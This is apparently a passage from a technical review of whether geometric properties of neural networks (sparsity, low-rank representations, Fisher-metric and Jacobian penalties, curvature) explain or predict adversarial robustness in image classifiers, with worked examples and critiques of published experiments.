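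Barsbey and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2018) as evidence that sparsity improves robustness, and Feng and colleagues (2025) as evidence that moderate sparsity helps while extreme sparsity hurts. In their own experiments, mild neuron sparsity slightly raised robust accuracy in ResNet18 and a wide ResNet, though not in VGG16. A penalty on individual weights also offset some of the harm from neuron sparsity under l∞ attacks.

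Sparsity can have opposite effects on sensitivity. Under an l∞ limit of ε, an attacker can change a unit's summed input by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If the unit's row has 100 equal weights and an l2 norm of 1, each weight is 0.1 and they sum to 10. With only four equal weights and the same norm, each weight is 0.5 and they sum to 2. In this example, sparsity within the row makes the unit five times less sensitive.

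If a matrix keeps the same Frobenius norm but has fewer nonzero rows, the attacker can change each remaining unit more. For example, a matrix might have a Frobenius norm of 10 and 100 equal weights in each nonzero row. If it has 100 equal rows, each has an l2 norm of 1, and the attacker can change each unit by 10ε. If four equal rows hold all the weight, each has an l2 norm of 5 and weights of 0.5, and the attacker can change each of those four units by 50ε.

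The benefit of sparse rows depends on the attack norm, as Nayebi and Ganguli described for heavy-tailed weights in linear classifiers. When an attack is limited in l2 norm, the most it can change a unit depends only on the l2 norm of that unit's row. This fits the finding that penalizing individual weights did not help spectrally compressible networks against l2 attacks.

### Low-rank representations

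Some of the evidence for protection comes from compressing representations instead of weights. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, pushed a layer's activations towards a low-dimensional linear subspace. During training they fitted a low-rank matrix that reproduces the activations and penalised the network for the error. Shrinking the activations would also lower this error, so they added a penalty that keeps the length of each activation vector near 1, though neither penalty fixes the scale of the weights.

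They trained ResNets on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD under an l∞ limit. In case the low-rank network's structure masked gradients, they also computed perturbations on an ordinary network and applied them to the low-rank one; these are the transferred attacks. The low-rank ResNet-18 in the table has the penalty at two layers, and the ResNet-50 at one.

| Network | Attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | At 20/255 |
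|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | Direct | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50, low-rank | Direct | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, low-rank | Transferred | 56.8% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | Direct | 26.7% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18, low-rank | Direct | 37.6% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18, low-rank | Transferred | 62.5% | 25.8% |

The striking ResNet-50 result shows two warning signs of gradient masking. The transferred attack was much more successful than the direct one, a sign that Athalye and colleagues listed, and direct attacks became hardly any more successful when the perturbation limit rose from 8/255 to 20/255. The low-rank ResNet-18 shows neither sign as clearly, and its gain at 8/255 is 11 points.

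Even that gain is uncertain because the attack was weak. The ordinary networks had 27% to 31% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the ordinary network on RobustBench scores 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 networks with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. To fool the ordinary network on 99% of images, DeepFool needed perturbations with an l2 length of 1.6% of the image's. For a network with the low-rank penalty at one layer, it needed 17%. But perturbations transferred from the ordinary network fooled the low-rank one at a length of only 4.7%, so the penalty increased the perturbation size needed by at most a factor of about three.

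Other comparisons in the same work suggest that low rank alone does not explain the improvement. Networks built with a low-rank weight matrix instead of the penalty were no more robust than ordinary ones, and sometimes less. The last hidden layer of an ordinary network already had an effective rank of about 10, so there was little for the penalty to remove there. Pruning individual weights in ResNet-50 reduced its robust accuracy from 31.0% to 14.5%.

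The networks with low-rank representations tolerated random noise better. With Gaussian noise added to about 40% of the pixels, the ordinary ResNet-18 classified 57.7% of images correctly, while the one with the penalty at one layer classified 75.1%.

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) offers evidence that does not depend on the strength of an attack. It uses the low-rank structure of natural images to improve certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation within a limit changes the prediction. Its l2 certificates for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 improved on those from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The paper also reports better certificates for l∞ perturbations.

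### Activation spectra that decay as 1/n

Researchers recording from about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex found that the nth largest eigenvalue of the activity's covariance was roughly proportional to 1/n. They conjectured that this spectrum balances expressive power against robustness. In theory, if there are infinitely many neurons and the eigenvalues decay too slowly, small changes to the image can cause abrupt changes in the response.

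Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed this spectrum on artificial networks. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units on MNIST and penalised departures from 1/n beyond the tenth eigenvalue. Without training on adversarial images, the penalised network was considerably more robust than an unpenalised one to FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks, both under l∞ limits.

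This is not evidence for compression, because the penalised network had a much higher effective dimension than the ordinary one. Nassar and colleagues measured effective dimension as the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the variance, which is about 880 for an exact 1/n spectrum over 2,000 units. At the opposite extreme, when they whitened the middle layer of a deeper network, giving every direction equal variance, the network became very fragile. Imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer then helped a convolutional network but not a fully connected one.

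Both attacks use gradients, and the sigmoid units could have saturated, which would make those gradients small. The penalty does not directly prevent saturation, because it compares each eigenvalue with the tenth and so controls the shape of the spectrum but not the scale of the weights or logits. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness was far below the state of the art.

A later search over exponents complicates the result. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) imposed spectra of the form 1/n^α and found that fully connected networks were more accurate and more robust with α around 2 to 3, while α around 1 was best on MNIST. Over 2,000 units, the participation ratio is about 41 for α = 1 and 2.5 for α = 2. The best degree of compression therefore seems to depend on the task.

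*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) also links faster spectral decay to greater robustness. It compares end-to-end training with a method that trains layers locally, and attributes the weaker robustness of end-to-end training to slower decay in the tail of its spectrum. The two methods may differ in other ways that affect robustness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the spectrum.

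### Neural collapse under attack

In neural collapse, the representations of each class shrink to a point, and with ten classes the points span nine dimensions. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that small adversarial perturbations destroy this arrangement in ordinary networks. The representations of the perturbed images jump from their own class's point towards another's.

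Representations in adversarially trained networks also collapse, but those of perturbed images form a similar arrangement that lines up with the one for unaltered images. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean then gives a robust classifier. Both kinds of network end up with about the same low dimension on unaltered images, so that dimension can't distinguish them. They differ in how far an attack can move the representation.

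Su and colleagues also found that the early layers keep a reliable arrangement on perturbed images but the later layers do not, so the damage seems to build up with depth.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A conventional attacker can't exploit a direction to which the network is insensitive, but that insensitivity exposes the network to another kind of error. In the two-class example with w = (3, 4), moving an input any distance along (0.8, −0.6) leaves the output unchanged. If the true class depended on that direction, the network would miss the change.

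Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that this happens in real classifiers. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class content of almost any image while keeping the network's hidden activations the same. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features are enough to separate the training images, using other features that also indicate the class barely lowers this loss.

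Training for robustness can make a network more vulnerable to perturbations that change an input's true class but not the network's output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports this effect in networks trained to resist perturbations up to a fixed norm, compared with undefended networks, even when the perturbations stay within that norm. Suppose the true class changes at a distance of 0.3 from an image, but training makes the output constant up to 0.4. The network then misclassifies inputs within 0.4 whose true class has changed. The usual measure of robust accuracy counts these outputs as correct because it is based on the assumption that no permitted perturbation changes the true class.

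### Features that share too few dimensions

A network can also become vulnerable when a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in its activations. With too few dimensions, these directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference.

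Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions represents 100 features by unit vectors and reads each feature by projecting onto its vector. If the vectors are spread out as evenly as possible, the squared dot products of any one vector with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. Changing the input features by an l2 length of ε can then change one reading by up to √5 × ε, about 2.2ε. With perpendicular vectors, the largest change is ε.

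*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found this effect in small networks, where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only cautious claims about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units and varied how often the features were active, because rarely active features produce more superposition. Under a one-step l2 attack, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dropped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved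 the average interference between features.

This experiment did not hold the scale of the weights fixed. Gorton and Lewis measure superposition by the squared Frobenius norm of the weights, so networks with more superposition had larger weights by definition. Some networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which they take as a sign that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

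To study real networks, they used ResNet18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different l2 limits. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time, and found lower reconstruction error in the more robust networks. They interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But robust networks may instead keep less detail about each image, which would also make their activations easier to reconstruct. The experiment varied robustness and measured superposition, so it does not show that reducing superposition makes a real network robust.

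In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network squeezes the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The best l2 perturbation to turn class j into class k is proportional to

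W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that maps the input into the bottleneck and w_j and w_k are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. The attack therefore changes the evidence for unrelated classes too, to the extent that their directions overlap with w_k − w_j. PGD found almost the same perturbations. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

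With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation limit, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the correct answer. With a fixed number of dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes increased. Attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced a common arrangement and 5% when the features were independent.

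The tests on image classifiers measured the structure of the attacks, not robust accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck before the output layer of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they compared how the perturbation moved the logits of uninvolved classes with how much the directions of those classes overlap with w_k − w_j. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect without a bottleneck. It reduced the number of principal components that explained 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

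Part of this rise would occur in any case. In a plane, a shift towards another class can vary in only one other direction, so its effect on the remaining classes is largely determined. The correlations show that attacks follow the overlaps between classes, but not how much those overlaps reduce the size of the perturbation needed.

### Which directions remain

These results conflict less if we consider how much a layer stretches a perturbation relative to the image. One of the two matrices with a Frobenius norm of 10 stretches four of the 100 directions by a factor of 5. If an image is spread evenly over all 100 directions, 4% of its squared length lies in those four, so the layer multiplies its length by √0.04 × 5 = 1. If the image lies entirely within the four sensitive directions, the layer multiplies its length by 5.

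| Matrix and image | Image | Worst perturbation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal singular values, any image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four singular values, image spread evenly | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Four singular values, image within the four | 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the middle row, concentration makes the worst perturbation five times larger relative to the image. In the last row, the relative size of the worst perturbation stays the same, and random noise becomes five times smaller relative to the image. The networks of Barsbey and colleagues resemble the middle row, since attacks changed their representations by a larger fraction as compressibility rose. The last row may explain why low-rank representations helped against random noise in Sanyal and colleagues' tests. It may also explain Awasthi and colleagues' improved certificates, because randomized smoothing depends on classifying noisy images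 correctly.

The number of classes also limits how far a representation can be compressed without bringing the classes closer together. Ten class directions can be equally spaced in nine dimensions. A representation of length 1 that points along its own class direction is then 0.745 from the nearest decision boundary. Even if the ten directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart and the distance falls to 0.309.

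The remaining disagreement is partly about the quality of the tests. Most of the evidence for protection comes from gradient attacks that failed on networks whose logits could take any scale, so the attacks may have been too weak. The certificates are an exception, but they rely on the low-rank structure of the images, not on concentrating a network's weights.

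## Does penalising sensitivity or curvature in training make networks robust?

If a network's geometry makes it robust, changing the geometry should change its robustness. Researchers can test this by adding a penalty on sensitivity or curvature to the training loss, training a network with and without it, and attacking both versions. This is a better test than comparing finished networks with different geometry, because those usually differ in other ways too. The results can still be misleading, because a penalty may also change the network's confidence or make gradient attacks less effective.

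### A penalty on the Jacobian

Nayebi and Ganguli considered a penalty on the whole Jacobian too expensive for large networks. Computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimated its size from a single pass. Their training loss is

cross-entropy + (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖²

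where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits z. To estimate ‖J‖², they draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, compute the gradient of v·z with respect to the input, and multiply its squared length by the number of classes. The average over all v is exactly ‖J‖². A single estimate can be far off. With ten classes, its standard deviation can reach 1.22 times the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar norms reduces this to about 0.12. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

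They compared the penalty with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each table cell gives the accuracy on unaltered test images, then the Jacobian norm.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9%, 32.9 | 76.8%, 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2%, 4.6 | 77.8%, 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6%, 21.5 | 80.7%, 184.2 |
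| Jacobian penalty | 99.0%, 1.1 | 75.4%, 4.0 |

A network can't lower this penalty by becoming more confident. In the two-class example with w = (3, 4), multiplying w by ten makes the Fisher metric at x almost vanish but multiplies ‖J‖² by 100. Shrinking the logits lowers the penalty but raises the cross-entropy. The combined loss therefore favours a large lead with a small slope, and a large lead relative to the slope keeps the decision boundary far from the input.

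Hoffman and colleagues attacked the networks with Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack and with PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They plot the results without listing robust accuracies. They could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found without losing much accuracy on unaltered images. This gain is far smaller than the thirtyfold fall in the Jacobian norm on MNIST. The norm at an image doesn't determine the distance, because the top class's lead over the others can shrink along with the slope, and the slope can rise on the way to the boundary.

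On MNIST the penalty alone beat adversarial training, but that baseline was weak because it used FGSM examples with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD test allowed changes of 0.125. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to adversarial training helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack but gave mixed results under PGD at larger perturbations. The MNIST network also had tanh units, which can saturate, and neither attack corrects for saturation in the hidden layers, so the tests may overstate its robustness. This objection applies less to the CIFAR-10 networks, which used ReLUs.

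In a single preliminary run on ImageNet, the penalty improved resistance to both attacks but made no visible difference to random noise.

### A penalty on the top Fisher eigenvalue

The top eigenvalue λ_max of the input metric G gives the largest KL divergence that a small l2 step can cause. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, wanted to add μλ_max(G) to the training loss, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Because G is too large to handle directly, they made two replacements:

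1. They replaced G with the Fisher metric on the output probabilities themselves, which has one row per class.
2. They replaced the top eigenvalue of that smaller matrix with its trace, which is at least as large.

This leaves the penalty

μ Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

The penalty no longer contains the Jacobian, so it does not measure how fast the output changes with the input. It is lowest when every class has the same probability, so it penalises confident predictions.

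Such a penalty can even raise the eigenvalue it is meant to reduce. In the two-class example, multiplying w = (3, 4) by 0.4 leaves the decision boundary in place and lowers the sum of 1/pᵢ at x from 150 to 9.5, but it raises the top eigenvalue of G from 0.166 to 0.42.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty pulls the probabilities together and argue that only their order matters for accuracy. They used μ = 0.02 in several MNIST tests. With that value, ten classes and a cross-entropy loss, the pull is so strong that the total loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of only about 0.31.

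Their tests at fixed perturbation sizes used only single-step attacks. On MNIST, with μ = 0.022, the network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. The eigenvector attack of Zhao and colleagues, at an l2 length of 6, fooled it on fewer than 10% of images, but other single-step attacks of that length fooled a similar network on more than 60%. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, their tests used only the eigenvector attack.

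They also used several multi-step attacks on MNIST to search for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network. The average l∞ size of the perturbations found by PGD rose from 0.073 to 0.110. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the reported l2 values rose from 0.00145 to 0.00204, but these are too small to be ordinary l2 lengths for MNIST. If they are mean squared changes per pixel, the l2 lengths are 1.07 and 1.26, a gain of about 19%.

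The penalty may therefore have helped somewhat on MNIST. Shen and colleagues don't report λ_max for the trained networks or compare them with adversarially trained ones, so the experiment can't show that a smaller eigenvalue produced the gain.

### Keeping the sensitivity constant

Pushing the metric towards zero at the training images can favour flat stretches that end in sharp peaks. An alternative is to aim for constant sensitivity using a partial isometry, a map that ignores some directions and preserves lengths in all directions perpendicular to them. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye apply this idea to classifiers in *Adversarial robustness with partial isometry*.

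With output lengths measured by the Fisher metric, and allowing for a constant scale c, a partial isometry for C classes satisfies

G = cP

where P projects an input change onto C − 1 perpendicular directions. All the non-zero eigenvalues of G are then equal to c. If this held throughout a region around a confidently classified image, the boundary would be at least (π/2)/√c away, by the argument from Fisher distance given earlier. For the standard CIFAR-10 l2 limit of 0.5, c could be as large as π², or about 9.9.

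Constant sensitivity makes this guarantee as strong as possible. With two classes, the probability at distance t from the boundary would be

p = ½(1 + sin(√c t))

until it reaches 1. If √c = π/2, it reaches 1 at t = 1, and the guaranteed distance there is also exactly 1. The sigmoid with w = (3, 4) also has its boundary at a distance of 1 from x, but the same argument guaranteed only 0.56.

During training, the algorithm can check the condition only at the points where it evaluates the penalty. If these are the training images, the guarantee doesn't follow, because the metric can still rise between an image and the decision boundary.

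### A penalty on the distance between outputs

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, penalised how far an attack can move the output. Their method, FIRE, uses the loss

−log p_y(x) + λ × max over permitted δ of d²

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class and d is the Fisher distance between the outputs for x and x + δ:

d = 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢ(x) pᵢ(x + δ)))

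This is the distance along the sphere of radius 2 on which the output distributions lie. During training, PGD searches for the δ that maximises d, so FIRE is a form of adversarial training. It most resembles TRADES, which uses the KL divergence in place of d². For small output changes, the KL divergence is about d²/2, so the two penalties are nearly proportional. They differ for large changes because d² can't exceed π², while the KL divergence has no upper limit.

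Picot and colleagues tested large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at an l∞ limit of 8/255. The table includes self-adaptive training, which uses the network's own predictions to soften the training labels.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.56% | 44.07% |
| TRADES | 84.79% | 52.12% |
| FIRE | 85.98% | 51.45% |
| Self-adaptive training | 83.39% | 53.11% |
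| FIRE with self-adaptive training | 83.70% | 53.26% |

FIRE was far more robust than PGD adversarial training, but only slightly more robust than TRADES. In a separate comparison with the same training settings, TRADES scored 85.84% on unaltered images and 50.47% under attack, about one point of robust accuracy below FIRE. FIRE led by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 points on MNIST at a limit of 0.3.

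Even FIRE's small advantage over TRADES may not come from the geometry. Picot and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 12 for FIRE, after experiments on CIFAR-10, and to 6 for TRADES. For small output changes, 6 times the KL divergence is about 3d², where d is the Fisher-Rao distance. FIRE's penalty is 12d², so it was about four times as strong. The two TRADES results in these comparisons also differ from each other by 1.65 points, which is more than the gap between the methods.

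Additional training data had a much larger effect. With 500,000 extra images and a slightly smaller network, FIRE reached 59.97% robust accuracy, compared with 59.69% for the best competing method trained on the same data. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the same limit.

To motivate the penalty, Picot and colleagues compare two linear classifiers with two input entries and point out that the more robust one has a flatter output. Their formula for the error under an l2 attack of length ε suggests a different explanation:

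error = Φ((ε‖θ‖ − θ·μ) / √(θᵀΣθ))

Here θ is the weight vector, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the inputs in one class. The other class has mean −μ. Doubling θ makes the output steeper but leaves the error unchanged, because the error depends only on the direction of θ. In the paper's example, the direction that is most accurate on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of 78.4% on them and 18.3% under attack, while the most robust direction has 60.8% and 30.9%. In this example, then, a flatter output accompanied the robustness but did not cause it.

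A very strong penalty makes the output almost independent of the input, which destroys accuracy. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) expresses this trade-off through the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from data with little Fisher information about it.

*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) uses a penalty based on the Fisher–Rao norm. This norm measures a model's complexity and is different from the Fisher–Rao distance between its outputs. The paper adds the penalty to existing forms of adversarial training, so it doesn't test whether a flat map is enough on its own to make a network robust.

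### A penalty on the curvature of the loss

If an attacker changes an input by r, the loss changes by approximately

g·r + ½ rᵀHr

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the input Hessian. (Sharpness, by contrast, concerns the weights.) A penalty on g reduces the first term, and a penalty on curvature reduces the second. Curvature matters to an attacker because a loss with a small gradient at the image can still rise quickly further away.

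For the cross-entropy, the input Hessian is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)Hᵢ

where Hᵢ is the input Hessian of logit i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is exactly the input metric G. In a ReLU network the logits are linear between folds, so the second term is zero almost everywhere. Penalising H at the training images of such a network therefore amounts to penalising G, and the network can lower both by becoming more confident.

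An algorithm can detect bending further from x by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at x + hv, where v is a direction and h is the step length. The result depends on h. The table shows how much the gradient changes in the two-class example when the step points from x towards the boundary, which is a distance of 1 away.

| Step length h | w = (3, 4) | w = (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
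| 1 | 2.5 | 25 |

The rescaled classifier looks almost perfectly flat when measured with the shorter step and ten times as curved as the original when measured with the longer one, although the two classifiers make identical decisions. A curvature penalty is therefore informative about robustness only if it measures the loss over distances comparable to those an attacker can use.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues make the strongest published claim for curvature in their review. They say that penalising curvature during otherwise ordinary training makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does, which can take up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training. If they are right, this would be better causal evidence than FIRE, because the training algorithm changes the geometry without running a full attack at each step.

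The review gives no robust accuracies for these defences, and it isn't an independent assessment, because one of its authors, Moosavi-Dezfooli, co-published a curvature penalty in 2019. That was a year before AutoAttack appeared, and comparable results under the attacks of that time might not hold under stronger ones, especially if the penalty flattens the loss around the images and leaves PGD little gradient to follow.

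The review also points to randomized smoothing, which lowers the curvature of the loss by averaging over noisy copies of an image. But its robustness certificates depend on how the predictions for those copies are divided among the classes, so they don't show that lower curvature would protect a network without the averaging.

### Controlling distances layer by layer

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025, revised in July 2026) changes the geometry of each hidden layer separately. The training algorithm starts with the first layer, freezes it when it is finished, and then trains the next. The loss for each layer is

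|R − α| + β × cross-entropy

R is the average squared distance between activations of images from different classes, divided by the average for images from the same class. α is the target value for R. To calculate the cross-entropy, the algorithm computes class scores from the layer's activations using fixed random weights, which it later discards. It trains a permanent output layer at the end.

The target doesn't force the classes into tight clusters. In a test with two digits, α was 1.1. If both classes have the same total variance s², the average squared distance between two images from the same class is 2s². For images from different classes, it is 2s² plus the squared distance between the class centres. A ratio of 1.1 therefore means the centres are only about 0.45s apart.

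The main experiments used networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units, on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. Networks trained layer by layer were about as accurate on unaltered images as ordinarily trained ones, but lost accuracy more slowly as FGSM attacks or Gaussian noise grew stronger. Readouts from deeper layers were more robust than those from earlier layers. The paper plots these results and summarises robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength.

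FGSM is a weak test for this design, because tanh units can saturate, as the units in the 2017 networks did. The penalty doesn't prevent saturation, since multiplying all activations by a constant leaves R unchanged, and R doesn't measure the slope between one image and the next. A convincing test would use AutoAttack at standard limits and an adaptive attack that works around any saturated units.

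### Training on the most sensitive direction

Wei and colleagues use the Fisher metric to generate examples for adversarial training. Their method, SCP, moves each colour value up or down by 8/255, according to the sign of the matching entry in the metric's top eigenvector, then trains on both the altered and original images. They also tested SPP, which uses no eigenvectors and instead takes several gradient steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

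The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack is AutoAttack with an l2 limit of 0.5, and the last column gives the median top eigenvalue of the input metric.

| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Median eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

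SCP beat PGD training by 8 points of robust accuracy without losing accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack is also much stronger than the attacks used to test the other Fisher-based penalty, by Shen and colleagues.

However, SCP trains with an l∞ limit of 8/255, which allows perturbations of l2 length up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, while the AutoAttack test allowed only 0.5. The missing l∞ test matters because SCP takes a single step, and Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training at large limits gave no resistance to PGD. The 70.47% also can't be compared with the RobustBench record of 73.71%, which is for the l∞ limit.

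The eigenvalues do not explain the results well. SCP's median eigenvalue was a quarter of SPP's, but its robust accuracy was just 0.3 points higher. TRADES had twice the median eigenvalue of PGD training but was more robust. Some of these differences could come from how confident the networks are.

SPP also scored higher than SCP under ten steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack (60.33% against 55.25%), though Wei and colleagues don't state a limit on the size of these perturbations. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SPP also scored higher under AutoAttack (24.30% against 23.20% for ResNet-18). The gains over PGD training therefore don't depend on following the top Fisher eigenvector.

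### Adversarial training also flattens the network

Adversarial training also reduces curvature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once on l2 adversarial examples. The ordinary network's loss was highly curved along a few input directions, while the adversarially trained network's loss was much flatter. Adversarially trained networks also tend to have decision boundaries that curve less on average and lie further from the images.

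Training against the small l2 perturbation that most changes the network's output distribution is nearly the same as penalising λ_max, the top eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input, because the largest KL divergence that a step of length ε can cause is about ε²λ_max/2. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) argues more generally that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the Fisher information of the representation with respect to the input.

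Training on random noise is less effective for the same reason. Noise of length ε causes an average divergence of ε² × trace(G)/(2n), where n is the number of input entries. With ten classes, G has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so on CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, the average divergence is at most 0.3% of the divergence in the worst direction. Training on noise therefore only weakly penalises sensitivity in that direction.

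The equivalence holds only for small steps. At the perturbation limits used in practice, the output can change much more than the metric at the image predicts, as it did in the two-class example. PGD searches the region the attacker can reach, whereas a penalty on the metric at the image does not. This may be why adversarial training remains the standard against which the other penalties are judged.

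The reverse result doesn't show that flatness causes robustness, because a more distant boundary can itself make the network flatter. Suppose the output moves directly from a confident prediction to a tie between two classes, and the predicted class starts with a probability of 0.993. The Fisher length of this path is 1.41, whatever the distance to the boundary. If training moves the boundary from a distance of 1 to 2 while the starting confidence stays the same, the average sensitivity along the path has to fall by half, whether or not flatness helped move the boundary.

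## Can geometric measurements predict which networks are robust?

Strong attacks take a lot of computing time, so a geometric score would be useful if it could rank networks by robustness without attacking them. The ranking would have to match the results of strong attacks and stay the same when we multiply a network's logits by a positive constant, since that doesn't change any of its decisions.

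One simple score with this second property is the predicted class's lead in logits divided by the slope of that lead. In the two-class example, this is 5/5 = 1 for w = (3, 4) and 50/50 = 1 for w = (30, 40), which is the true distance to the boundary in both cases. In a deep network, the slope changes on the way to the boundary, so the ratio is only an estimate. The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to correct for this by using the largest slope among random points near the input.

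### The largest Fisher eigenvalue as a score

Zhang and colleagues proposed a robustness score based on λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the input metric G. They average either λ_max or 1/λ_max over 500 test images. A low average λ_max, or a high average 1/λ_max, should indicate a robust network.

Their images have 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so G would have about 23 billion entries. To avoid building it, they write G = QΛQᵀ, where column k of Q is the gradient of log pₖ and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The much smaller matrix

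P = Λ^(1/2) Qᵀ Q Λ^(1/2)

has the same top eigenvalue and only one row per class, because AAᵀ and AᵀA always share their non-zero eigenvalues (here A = QΛ^(1/2)). In a timing test on random matrices with 100,000 input entries, solving for the eigenvalues of P directly took 0.0016 seconds for ten classes and 30 seconds for 10,000. Power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly until it lines up with the top eigenvector, took 1.4 seconds for 10,000 classes.

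Zhang and colleagues also offer a version of their measure for networks whose gradients are hidden. It moves the image slightly in random directions and keeps the largest response. But in a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the most sensitive one, so this version gives values that are far too low. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 it gave 0.0032, while the gradient version gave 0.73. On chest X-rays it gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95. Zhang and colleagues call the two versions consistent because both put the datasets in the same order, but the ratio between the datasets is about 8 with gradients and only 1.75 without them.

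### A predicted order of architectures

Zhang and colleagues also used the score to make a prediction about architectures. They start from the upper bound on λ_max given earlier, which is proportional to ‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian. (The paper's appendix includes the factor of 2 missing from its main text.) They then bound ‖J‖ by multiplying contributions from the layers. A plain layer contributes the largest singular value of its weights, and a residual block, which adds its input to its output, contributes 1 plus the product of its two layers' largest singular values.

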